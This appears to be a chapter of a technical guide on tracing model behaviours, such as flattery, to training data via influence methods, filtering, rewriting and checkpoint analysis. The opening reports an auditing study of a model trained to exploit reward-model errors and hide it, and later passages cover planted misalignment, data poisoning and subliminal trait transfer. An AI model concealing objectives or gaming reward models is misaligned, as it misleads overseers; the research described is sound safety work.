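*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective and its source without knowing what to look for. One group at Anthropic trained a model to respond in whatever way reward models would score highly, based on what it had learned about them. Reward models are the networks that score responses in some forms of reinforcement learning. The group invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and trained the model on artificial documents describing them. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five.

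Of the four teams that investigated, three had the model and a representative sample of its training data. All three identified the objective by finding the small part of the data that described the errors. Some used sparse autoencoder latents that were highly active on those documents, and others got the model to reveal information that led them to the documents. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and failed to identify the objective.

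The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later found that the same solution could have come from a simpler search that compares texts by their embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning). This is encouraging for anyone who has the data but no tools for studying the model's internals. The game does not show how much access to the data alone helped, because the fourth team had access to neither the data nor the model's internals. We also can't rank the techniques from this game, because only four teams took part and they differed in size and background.

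The objective was unusually easy to find in the data because the documents stated the errors outright. Marks and colleagues warn that some of the techniques may work less well when a behaviour comes from many scattered influences. The flattering model's training data probably contains no explicit statement about praise, so a search there would have to start from examples of praise.

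## Testing a ranking by changing the data and retraining

If the top-ranked examples cause the flattery, a model retrained without them should flatter less. The developer can remove them, repeat the fine-tuning from the same checkpoint and measure the praise again. But a drop alone doesn't confirm the ranking, because removing a random tenth of the data would also remove about a tenth of whatever caused the flattery. The developer therefore needs to compare this model with one retrained after removing the same number of examples at random.

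Suppose the model opens 30% of its answers with praise. Removing the 100,000 top-ranked examples lowers this to 22%, and removing 100,000 random ones lowers it to 26%. The benefit of the ranking is

selection effect = rate after the random change − rate after the same change to the top-ranked examples

which is 4 points here. The other 4 points of the drop would have come from removing any 100,000 examples. The same comparison works when the developer doubles the weight of the examples or rewrites them.

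### Models trained with and without a pattern

Rankings are hard to judge because the correct ranking is usually unknown. Sindlinger and colleagues addressed this by training pairs of small models. They chose four grammatical patterns, used a parser to find the sentences containing each one, and trained one model on all the text and another on the text without those sentences. Then they tested both models on pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If only the model trained on all the text prefers the correct sentence, it probably learned the pattern from the removed sentences, and a good influence method should rank those sentences highly.

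The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. At the largest size, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54% on words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy also fell to chance or below for reflexives like "himself" and for the word order of questions. It stayed high only for sentences like "There are few cars". Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some of these sentences, and the pattern is also easy to learn.

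They then scored five million training sentences with plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. For each test pair, they ranked the training sentences by

contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect one

The subtraction cancels much of what the two test sentences share, such as the boy and the injury. In most combinations of pattern, method and model size, training sentences with the pattern had a higher average contrast than the rest. For the largest models, the table gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern, or both halves of the fact.

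| What the model learned | Example | Best influence method | BM25 keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from mixed public text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 35% | lower |
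| Facts, from Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 26% | lower |

BM25 scores perfectly on reflexives because the two test sentences differ in one word, and a search for that word finds it. The contrast puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts, because comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the two countries to search for. Any sentence about France then scores about as well as one that also mentions Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, BM25 improved substantially.

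A developer often has no incorrect counterpart to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there", questions and facts, but it wasn't enough for reflexives or for words that need a negation. For flattery, however, the same answer without the compliment is a natural counterpart.

Most of the other top-ranked sentences for the grammatical patterns were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" also has a pronoun that refers back to the boy. For "anymore", the ranking included sentences that had a negation but no word like "anymore", or such a word but no negation. A developer who counted only complete examples of the pattern would therefore underrate the ranking.

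The top-ranked sentences for facts were less convincing. In the Wikipedia model, K-FAC's top ten contained both halves of the fact in 19% of cases and only one half, such as Paris without France, in 66%. About 22% were fragments with no verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame scaling every gradient to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Other highly ranked sentences had the phrase "capital of" with the wrong country or with no place name from the question.

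The facts were also a weaker test, because removing the sentences that supported them had a small effect. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell from 20.5% to 17.3%, a loss of about 100 facts. The full model knew 261 facts that the filtered model did not, so the filtered model must have known about 160 that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to competition between answers. For example, a model may correctly name "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic once "Warsaw" is removed from the data. Chance could also produce such gains, since each model was trained only once and the two runs used different data orders. Some of the 261 facts may never have depended on the removed sentences, in which case the low score on facts is partly due to the test itself.

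K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The experiment measures how well these methods find a known cause in small models. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence their filter caught, so their results don't show the effect of removing only a method's highest-ranked sentences.

### Filtering out a planted behaviour

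In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee removed the top-ranked examples. They first checked that their methods worked on a planted behaviour, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model on the rest.

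| Method that chose the examples | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation direction | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every example from −5 to 5 against a rubric. Rosser and Lee trained the probe on synthetic responses at the two ends of the rubric. The activation method measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on each example and compared this with the average shift on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

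EK-FAC hardly improved on random removal. Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so the difference of 1.8 points could easily be sampling error, even before allowing for variation between training runs. EK-FAC also removed more bad examples than the activation method, but left twice as much misalignment. Some bad examples may matter more than others, or the two runs may have differed by chance. Either way, counting the bad examples a method catches is a poor substitute for retraining.

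The judge and the probe succeeded on an easy problem, because half the data was bad and that half came from a different source and covered a narrower subject than the rest. The developer of the flattering model can't expect bad examples to be so easy to separate from the others.

### Filtering out everyday habits

Rosser and Lee then tried the same methods on habits that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned the mid-trained Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights, using a LoRA adapter and about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of the original fine-tuning set. They looked at seven habits:

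- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each habit and method, they removed the top 10% of examples, and then the top 25%, retrained the model, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers to 100 questions. For every habit except refusal, no method did better than removing the same number of examples at random.

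Only about 0.2% of the examples use "valid" together with words like "feeling" or "concern". The researchers removed fifty times that many examples, and the retrained model told users that their feelings were valid just as often as before. For the habit of presenting both sides, they removed increasing amounts of data in the order of the judge's ranking. The habit declined, but at about the same rate as when they removed examples at random.

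The probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks came from a training run that had barely turned the model into an assistant. The resulting model scored like the mid-trained model on all the other habits too. A developer who measured only the habit of interest would have counted this run as a success.

Rosser and Lee also edited the data, deleting all the asterisks that mark bold type, so none of the training responses contained bold. The retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before.

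For refusal, however, removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced the behaviour more than random removal did, and the probe cost much less than the judge. The researchers also tested adding examples. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems did not refuse more than the mid-trained model, but refusals appeared when they added the top-ranked 25% of examples to its training data. The natural control is to add a random 25% instead. Xiao and Aranguri also changed compliance with harmful requests by removing preference pairs, so the two studies agree on the kind of behaviour that a developer can filter out.

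### Habits that training teaches and habits it brings out

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the failures. Fine-tuning may teach the habits through tiny contributions from nearly all the examples, so that no group of them is responsible. Or the mid-trained model may already have the habits as part of an assistant-like character, which almost any fine-tuning on questions and answers brings out.

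When they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, all the habits except refusal appeared, although bold type and the validation of feelings were weaker. This result fits the second explanation better, because a solution to a coding problem seems unlikely to teach a model to present both sides of a political issue. It doesn't rule out the first explanation, because coding solutions could contain faint signs of the same habits.

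The mid-trained model itself provides stronger evidence. Before fine-tuning, its answers often strayed from the question, and only 14.5% were usable as an assistant's, compared with 49% after the short fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee tried starting its reasoning with "Okay," and also counted only the usable answers. Its habits moved towards those of the fine-tuned model in every case. The gap closed completely for some habits but remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusing.

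They also cut off responses from the published fine-tuned model just before a habit appeared, then had both the mid-trained and the published model continue the text. For most habits, the mid-trained model continued in much the same way as the published one. The exceptions were again validating feelings and refusing, which fine-tuning seems to have taught. The other habits plausibly came from Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that was part of the mid-training data and that the developers later reused for fine-tuning.

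If mid-training put the habits in place, filtering should work better on a model that skipped it. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the pretrained model from before mid-training for four times as long, and it developed mostly the same habits. They tested filtering on two of these habits, and it worked better than it had on the mid-trained model, especially for validating feelings. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also reproduced the habits less fully. Both results favour the second explanation, though the improvement in filtering was modest.

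The second explanation doesn't account for the validation of feelings in the original experiment. Fine-tuning apparently taught the mid-trained model this habit, but removing the examples most likely to have taught it made no difference. The more likely cause is that many examples each contributed to the habit.

The size of the experiment limits all these conclusions. Half of the fine-tuned model's answers were still unusable, compared with 2% for the published model. Models that scored lower on a habit often scored lower as assistants too. Training on a hundred times as many examples could teach habits that this short run only brought out.

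The developer of the flattering model can use two of these tests before starting a large retraining run. They can cut off the new model's answers just before the compliment and see how often the old model completes them with praise. They can also fine-tune the old model on code alone. If the praise still appears, removing flattering examples from the fine-tuning data is unlikely to get rid of it.

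### Rewriting the examples instead of removing them

An influence score estimates the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) tested whether high-scoring examples are also useful for changes other than reweighting. They studied abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

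Their target quantity was the average log-probability of abstaining responses to 300 questions, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They scored all the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and selected the highest-scoring 2.5% and the lowest-scoring 2.5%. One high-scoring example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal to give one. A low-scoring example paired the question of whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison.

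Luo and colleagues then changed each group in four ways: they deleted the examples, doubled their weight, replaced the responses with abstentions, or replaced the responses with attempts to answer. They made the same changes to matched random examples and kept the order of the training data fixed across runs. They measured the share of unanswerable questions on which the retrained model abstained.

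Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak, unstable effects that were no better than doing the same to random examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Varying the weight did not produce a consistent trend either. Rewriting examples moved abstention up or down as intended, and by considerably more than rewriting random ones did. In most models, rewriting the high-scoring examples had a large early effect that faded during training, while the effect of rewriting the low-scoring ones tended to grow.

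The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the larger OLMo 2 model. The table shows the model's scores on two safety tests, where higher means safer, after changes to the highest-ranked examples or to random ones.

| Change | HarmBench, high-scoring examples | HarmBench, random examples | Jailbreak test, high-scoring examples | Jailbreak test, random examples |
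|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

If the scores are right, deleting the high-scoring examples should make the model less safe, and doubling their weight should make it safer. Deleting them did less harm than deleting random examples, and doubling their weight made the model slightly less safe on both tests. Rewriting them had much larger effects. But on the jailbreak test, the choice of examples made little difference, since rewriting random examples to comply did almost as much damage as rewriting the high-scoring ones.

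Rewriting examples as refusals also worsened the model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. The score fell from 0.516 to 0.252, while the same change to random examples left it at 0.504. The abstention experiment had no comparable side effect. Its gains were largest for the two kinds of unanswerable question used to compute the scores, and precision did not drop much.

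These results count against using influence scores to decide which examples to delete. The scores failed to predict the effects of deleting examples or giving them extra weight, even though these are the changes closest to what the scores estimate. The failure may come from the size of the changes, because the experiments removed or doubled hundreds or thousands of examples at once, or from the approximations in EK-FAC. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

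Rewriting the examples worked, which is good evidence that the influence scores identify examples related to the behaviour. A probe for unanswerable questions also gave higher readings on both the high-scoring and the low-scoring examples than on the training data as a whole. Luo and colleagues compared selecting examples by influence score with selecting them by this probe. The probe worked about as well for making the model abstain less, but much less well for making it abstain more, because many of the examples selected with it already had abstaining responses and there was little left to change. Selecting by influence score gave more examples where a different response would teach the model something new. Other selection methods, including TRAK, also had smaller or shorter-lived effects.

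None of this shows that the original examples caused the model to abstain as often as it did. Rewriting adds new information to the data, and a few thousand new abstentions on suitable questions can raise abstention regardless of what the old responses taught. The developer of the flattering model could therefore try replacing flattering responses with plain ones, leaving the questions unchanged, even without being sure what caused the flattery. But rewriting can also achieve nothing, as when Rosser and Lee deleted bold type.

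### Traits that no example mentions

In all these experiments, a person reading the data could in principle recognise the relevant examples, but this is not possible with subliminal learning. In distillation, a common way to make a cheaper model, a student model trains on data that a teacher model generates. In subliminal learning, the student can pick up a trait of the teacher's from data unrelated to that trait. The cat-loving model in the section on model diffing learned its preference this way, from sequences of numbers.

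A team led by Alex Cloud and Minh Le of Anthropic published the main experiments in *Nature* in April 2026. They made GPT-4.1, the teacher model, favour owls, had it write lists of numbers and removed any reference to owls. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that a student model trained on these numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no preference for owls. EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* reports that students also inherited harmful behaviour, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student come from the same original model.

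Nobody fully understands the mechanism. The transfer happens even when the student sees only the tokens that the teacher wrote. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the effect would be unsurprising if the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, because those probabilities contain a lot of information about the teacher.

A developer can't conclude much from a student's answers without a control. *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that fine-tuning on any data is likely to change a model's answer to a question like "What is your favorite tree?" The 12% figure for owls is a control because it shows how often a student gives that answer after training on an ordinary teacher's numbers. The post also warns against reporting only the traits that transferred. A confusion matrix helps with both problems.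 Each row is a teacher with a different trait and each column is a trait measured in the students, so the matrix shows failures as well as successes.

In *GhostBusters* (2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda use this kind of transfer to test attribution methods. They note that judges can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that the task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across a dataset. Conmy had earlier found that negative emotion, blackmail by agents and political censorship all passed from teacher to student, even after he filtered out the documents that obviously showed them.

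Rosser and colleagues tested their method, GradDiff, on datasets from *Phantom Transfer*, a study in which some teachers had a planted trait and others did not. GradDiff identified the planted trait without a description of what to look for. This would help a team that suspects its teacher model passed something on but doesn't know what. The team would still not know which documents carry the trait. If the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset, replacing the teacher and generating the data again may be the better repair.

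If another model (the teacher) wrote some of the flattering model's fine-tuning data, the developer should also measure how much the teacher flatters. The teacher is a more likely source of the flattery if both models come from the same base model. To test whether it is the source, the developer could have an otherwise similar teacher that flatters less answer the same prompts, then repeat the fine-tuning with those answers instead.

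### When no single group of examples is responsible

A behaviour need not have a small set of causes. Suppose 20,000 of the two million fine-tuning examples each encourage praise, and the share of answers that open with praise is

30% × n / (n + 500)

where n is the number of such examples in the training data. With all 20,000, the rate is 29.3%. A perfect ranking that removes 10,000 of them lowers the rate to 28.6%. If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the formula in the first section gives about 170 runs of each kind to detect that change. The examples do cause the praise, because without any of them the rate would be zero. But there are so many more than the model needs that removing half has almost no effect.

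Adding examples is a more sensitive test in this situation. If the developer starts with data that contains none of them and adds 500, the rate goes from zero to 15%. Rosser and Lee did this in their refusal experiment, where they added the top-ranked examples to the coding data. But the test requires starting data that doesn't produce the behaviour, and even code alone produced most of the habits they studied.

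An example's effect can also depend on the rest of the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a large effect in another. Testing a suspect dataset alone can therefore be misleading, and a team that adds data to a mix it has already checked needs to retest the whole mix. When a behaviour comes from the combination of data, it makes little sense to ask what share of it each example caused.

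If removing the top-ranked examples changes the behaviour no more than removing random ones, there are at least three possible reasons. The ranking may be wrong, and testing it on a planted behaviour helps to identify this. The cause may be spread over more examples than the developer removed, and adding examples helps to check for that. The model may also have acquired the behaviour before this stage of training, and testing an earlier checkpoint helps to find out.

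### A procedure for a sound test

1. Choose the target quantity, the test prompts, the number of examples to change and the size of effect that would matter. Do this before looking at any retrained model.
2. Plant a behaviour with a known cause in a small part of the data and check that the ranking method finds it. If possible, make the planted examples as varied and as rare as the real cause is likely to be.
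3. Fine-tune on the unchanged data with several seeds to measure how much the target quantity varies between runs.
4. Remove the top-ranked examples, and separately remove several random sets of the same size. Match the random sets for length, source and subject, so that the runs don't also differ in these ways.
5. Retrain every version from the same checkpoint, with the same number of updates and the same set of seeds.
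6. Measure general ability along with the behaviour. If the model has also become a worse assistant, as in Rosser and Lee's misleading result with the probe, the drop says little about the ranking.
7. Repeat the test with a larger share of the data, then add the top-ranked examples to data that doesn't produce the behaviour. Again, compare with adding random examples.
8. If the aim is a repair, rewrite the top-ranked responses and compare with rewriting random ones.

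The formula gives six runs of each version when the standard deviation between runs is 2 points and the effect is 4 points. Comparing the unchanged data, the targeted removal and the random removal then takes 18 runs. At Olmo 3's price of about $18,000 per supervised fine-tuning run, testing one ranking with one amount of data would cost $324,000. Training a LoRA adapter on 1% of the data costs far less and is a sensible way to discard bad rankings first, but the developer would still have to repeat the most promising comparison with the full training recipe.

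## Tracing changes through the phases of pretraining

To find out whether a behaviour dates from before fine-tuning, a developer can run one test on checkpoints from the whole of training.

### Reading a series of checkpoints

This work requires models with published checkpoints. Pythia, a family of models released by the research group EleutherAI in 2023, has 154 checkpoints per model, from step 0 to step 143,000. Its training has no separate mid-training stage, so researchers can't use it to study the effects of one. They can use Olmo 3 for this, because Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint from all three stages of its base training.

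The test has to work on every checkpoint. Early checkpoints don't answer questions, so the share of answers that open with praise would be zero for them whatever they had learned. A better target quantity is the difference in log-probability between the same answer with and without the compliment, which the developer can compute for any checkpoint. The developer can also give each checkpoint the same short fine-tuning and compare the results, which shows how ready each one was to flatter.

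*How2Everything* (2026) includes a series of this kind for OLMo 2 7B, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on a test built from how-to instructions:

| Checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| Step 9,000 | 0.09 |
| Step 46,000 | 2.61 |
| Step 93,000 | 4.74 |
| Step 187,000 | 7.10 |
| Step 371,000 | 7.66 |
| Step 743,000 | 8.84 |
| Step 928,646 (end of pretraining) | 10.43 |
| After mid-training | 22.29 |

The model made two thirds of its pretraining gain in the first fifth of the steps. Someone with only the first and last pretraining checkpoints could not tell this from a steady climb or a sudden jump halfway through. The score then more than doubled during mid-training, which used under 4% of the tokens. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers made two changes during mid-training. They switched to a mix with more mathematics and high-quality text, and they lowered the learning rate steadily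 to zero. A lower learning rate can improve a model by itself, because the weights fluctuate less. To separate the two causes, a team could continue training from the last pretraining checkpoint on the old data while lowering the learning rate in the same way. Ettinger and colleagues also published smaller samples of Olmo 3's data, which let teams run such experiments with less compute.

The choice of metric can create a jump too. Suppose an answer counts only if all ten tokens are right, and the chance of getting each token right rises over five checkpoints from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the tokens are independent, the scores are 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. A plot of these scores looks like a sudden breakthrough, although per-token accuracy rose by the same amount each time. Multiple-choice tests can instead hide change, because once the right answer to a question is the most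 likely one, accuracy on that question can't rise further even if the answer's probability does. Plotting the right answer's log-probability next to the score guards against both errors.

### Crosscoders trained across checkpoints

Test scores show when a model's behaviour changes, but to find out when its internal representations change, researchers train a single crosscoder on several checkpoints. Each latent in the crosscoder has a separate direction for each checkpoint, and the length of that direction indicates how strongly the checkpoint represents the latent's concept.

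Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, using 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and the other with 6.9 billion. To check that length is a fair measure, they trained linear probes to detect latents from each checkpoint's activations. Probe error tended to be lower for latents with longer directions, with an average correlation of −0.87.

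Some latents existed in the random starting weights and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Until then, the model had mainly been learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and its loss had come close to the lowest value these statistics allow. Around the same step, most latents also rotated to directions almost at right angles to their old ones. A probe trained on a late checkpoint could therefore miss a concept that was already present in a very early one.

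Simple latents tended to appear first. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction latents, which respond when a pair of tokens repeats, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 latents, and its ratings correlated moderately (0.31) with when each latent peaked.

Ge and colleagues found that most latents lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This figure is more impressive than it sounds, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 7% of training. A latent that appeared at step 1,000 and persisted to the end would be present in 21 of the 32, or 66%.

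The latents also affected the model's behaviour. In a sentence like "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Latents for plural nouns appeared first during pretraining, followed by latents that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Switching off a few tens of the most important latents disrupted the model's performance on this task, and keeping only those latents largely preserved it.

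In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen by looking for shifts in accuracy and in the similarity of middle-layer activations. In a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, accuracy on matching verbs to subjects rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. This agrees well with Ge and colleagues' date for the first wave of new latents, around step 1,000, which is about 2 billion tokens into Pythia's training. The rise would look like a vertical step on a linear plot of all 286 billion tokens, but gradual on a logarithmic one.

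To see when each latent mattered, they estimated its indirect effect (IE), the amount by which switching it off weakens the model's preference for the correct word. They then computed each checkpoint's share of the total:

share for checkpoint c = |IE at c| / (sum of |IE| over all the checkpoints)

If a latent's effects are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 at three checkpoints, its shares of the total are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A latent with negligible effects could have the same shares, so Bayazit and colleagues set a minimum effect.

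At 1 billion tokens, several important latents responded to fragments of words, such as the "ans" in "vans". By 4 billion, the model had a latent for plural nouns that refer to people, and by 286 billion it had one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Accuracy hardly changed between the last two checkpoints, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this change. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, latents from early in pretraining were often specific to one language, while many later ones were shared by several. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents with the other languages, perhaps because their agreement rules are more complex.

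Bayazit and colleagues warn that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions. If a concept forms and disappears between two of the chosen checkpoints, the crosscoder won't find it. Adding checkpoints helps, but memory and computation grow in proportion to their number. The researchers also estimated each latent's effect from gradients, so switching the latent off might not have the estimated effect.

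Knowing exactly when a change happened doesn't help much in finding which data caused it. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so the text just before a new latent appears is much like the text everywhere else. The change may also have depended on everything the model had learned up to that point.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers another way to find stages in training. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set for the model to work as well as it does. Take all the settings near the current weights that raise the loss by no more than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region shrinks approximately as

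V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For a model with one weight θ and a loss of θ², dividing ε by 100 divides the range of acceptable values of θ by 10, so λ is ½. With a loss of θ⁴, the same change divides the range by only about 3.2, so λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A model with billions of weights can therefore have a low λ if many changes to those weights don't affect the loss, and such a model is simple in the theory's sense.

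According to the theory, learning balances low loss against low λ. When there is little data, learning can favor a simpler solution with a higher loss. As data accumulates, it shifts to a more complex solution with a lower loss, and this shift can be abrupt. A change in λ between checkpoints can therefore suggest a new stage even where the loss curve looks smooth. However, λ is one number for the whole model, so researchers need other tools to find out what the model learned.

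The theory describes an idealised learner that takes into account all possible settings of the weights, whereas training follows one path by gradient descent. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) say in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the link between the two is the main theoretical gap in their approach. They use the theory to make predictions, which they test on ordinary networks.

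### Examples that help early and hurt later

Their main prediction is that a training example's influence changes as the model moves from one stage to the next. At each checkpoint, they measure influence with the Bayesian influence function, which samples nearby weights and compares the losses on two examples, i and j. If these losses rise and fall together across the samples, extra training on i lowers the loss on j.

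Near a transition, some of the sampled weights belong to the old solution U and the rest to the new solution V. This adds a term to the covariance of the two losses:

π_U · π_V · (μ_i,U − μ_i,V) · (μ_j,U − μ_j,V)

where π_U and π_V are the shares of weights in each solution, and μ_i,U is the average loss on example i under the old one. Suppose the new solution lowers the loss by 2 on one example and by 1 on the other. The term is 0.5 when the shares are equal, but only 0.095 when they are 95% and 5%. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition. If the new solution is better for one example and worse for the other, the term is negative, and what had been a helpful example can become a harmful one.

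Lee and colleagues tested this on a small network that learns the properties of animals and plants. It first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. In the first stage, training on "dog" improves its predictions for "sparrow" because the two share the properties of animals. Once the network is learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes those predictions worse. Retraining without "dog" gave the same pattern. The researchers also removed examples for only short periods, and the effect was largest when the removal coincided with the predicted peak. The toy result is convincing because both the formula and the experiments that changed the data support it.

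In Pythia models, training on opening delimiters such as brackets helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa, very early in training, but soon began to hurt. The influence between repeated patterns started to grow around step 128, peaked at about step 30,000 and then declined. Using a crosscoder, Ge and colleagues dated most induction latents to between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The start of a change in influence and the appearance of a distinct latent are different events, so the date of a change, like the size of a jump, depends on the measurement. Lee and colleagues didn't retrain the Pythia models to check the influence results, but they did run a retraining experiment on a small language model. Giving repeated patterns extra weight sped up the formation of the mechanism that handles them, and the effect was larger when the mechanism was starting to form than before then.

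These reversals are a problem for methods such as TracIn, which add up an example's effects over the run. If an example raises the log-probability of a compliment by 0.03 early in training and lowers it by 0.03 later, its total is zero. That may be correct for the finished model, but it hides the example's part in forming the habit. A score computed only at the last checkpoint could even have the opposite sign from the example's effect while the habit was forming.

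### Inserting facts and watching them fade

A researcher who adds a text to the training data knows when the model saw it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) used this to follow how models learn facts. Each time a model saw a fact, the probability it assigned to that fact rose, and later training reversed part of the gain. The forgetting followed a power law, so it was fast at first and then slowed. Models forgot faster when their data contained duplicates and more slowly when they trained with larger batches. Surprisingly, pretraining on more data did not make a model significantly better at acquiring and keeping facts.

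*Hubble* (2025) describes models trained with texts inserted only during particular parts of the run. When Wikipedia passages were inserted 256 times, the models remembered them increasingly well until the last copy, then began to forget them. At the end of training, models that saw the insertions early remembered them less well than models that saw them late.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measures how strongly a model shows signs of having trained on a document, using a controlled OLMo 2 run with checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates. Documents inserted before update 4,000 produced a peak signal of 0.0843, while those inserted after update 20,000 reached only 0.0217, because the learning rate had fallen by then. Most of the early signal then disappeared. In the finished model, early documents left as strong a signal as late ones, which made it look as if the model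 had forgotten nothing. For example, if an early document starts at 0.08 and keeps a quarter of its signal, and a late one starts at 0.02 and keeps all of it, both end at 0.02.

Even the measurements at the checkpoints underestimate the forgetting, because the first came an average of 495 updates after the insertion, when part of the signal had already gone. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the other data the model was seeing at the time. With a different learning-rate schedule, the two effects wouldn't cancel so closely, which may be why the early insertions in *Hubble* ended up weaker.

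Given these results, a handful of early web pages is unlikely to have caused the model's flattery. Many texts throughout pretraining probably reinforced any habit that lasts until the end. But the experiments measured memory for particular passages and facts, and a general habit such as praise may fade at a different rate.

### Attribution for whole regions of a corpus

If many texts support an ability, ranking individual documents may be less useful than finding out which kinds of text matter. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) took the second approach with Olmo 3 7B to find out whether its social reasoning, such as working out why someone acted a certain way, depends on different text from its scientific reasoning.

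Olmo 3's pretraining data contains about 1.26 billion different documents. A classifier sorted 1.1 billion of them, mostly web pages and PDFs, by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 groups such as "health, news article". The sorting excluded specialised collections of code, mathematics and reference works. The largest group has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so the researchers took up to 10,000 from each group, for a total of 5.68 million documents and 10.5 billion tokens.

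They used TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients, to score every document's influence on four tests. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning. The other two tests, the social science questions and the science and technology questions from the MMLU benchmark, mainly test knowledge. This let the researchers check whether any pattern specific to SocialIQA came from its social subject matter or from the need to reason. They averaged the scores within each of the 576 groups of documents and expressed each average as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean of all the groups.

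SocialIQA's profile differed from those of the other three tests. Across the groups, its correlations with them were between 0.06 and 0.22, while those three correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. Even the profile for the social science questions was much closer to that for the science questions than to SocialIQA's. Literature and social life had a positive influence on SocialIQA and a negative one on the other tests, which drew more on technical documentation. The largest difference between social and scientific topics was also greater for the two reasoning tests (0.91) than for the two knowledge tests (0.63).

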